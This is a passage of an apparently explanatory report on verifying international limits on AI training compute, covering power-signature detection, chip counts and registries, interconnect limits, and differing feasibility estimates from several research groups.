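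The result depends on a complete and honest set of recordings. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making these recordings, the monitor can miss later training with no sign of a problem. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training, which exposes some but not all of these failures. The experiment also used a very small model on a single chip.

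A meter for the whole building may be enough to recognize large training runs. Training chips pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use dips at regular intervals. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The method identifies the kind of work but doesn't measure the amount, and nobody has yet tested it on a real data center.

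All of this still requires a chip count, because a verifier can only draw a fair sample of the work with a complete list of the chips that might have done it.

### How soon verifiers could use these methods

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of each method in November 2024 and estimated how long it would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips by identifier | High | Under 1 year |
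| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Logs of chip use | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data exchange between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Recorded signatures of permitted work | High | Under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Chain of custody for new chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Repeating parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |

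The estimate for compute accounting looks too optimistic compared with the last row. Declared chip-hours are easy to add up, but the total means little until someone can confirm the entries, and repeating the work is one of the main ways to do that.

With limits on data exchange between groups of chips, a verifier doesn't need to know how many operations the chips performed. Inspectors would confirm that the chips are in groups of, say, 128, and that the connections between groups are fast enough for serving text but too slow for large training runs. Better distributed training methods could make the limits ineffective. The limits may also do little against reinforcement learning, since about 80% of the GPUs in that stage of Beam's training were generating text.

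Harack and colleagues are more cautious, judging that states could not verify rules on data center computations today. Their more hopeful rating assumes five years of serious effort. They want a system that still works if military and intelligence agencies use the chips for secret work, so it can't depend on inspectors reading code. They therefore propose supplementing the special hardware with a separate data center, checked by all sides, that would analyze the evidence without revealing secrets.

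The two reports disagree less than they seem to, and Scher contributed to both. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of research, but they argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Their shorter estimates therefore depend on access that governments may refuse.

Baker and colleagues expect external sensors to leave significant error bars even at their best. They consider them most useful early in an agreement, while a small undeclared share of compute is still too little to do much harm. Security features built into the chips could eventually leave smaller errors, but existing features are probably too easy to defeat, and replacing them could mean replacing millions of chips.
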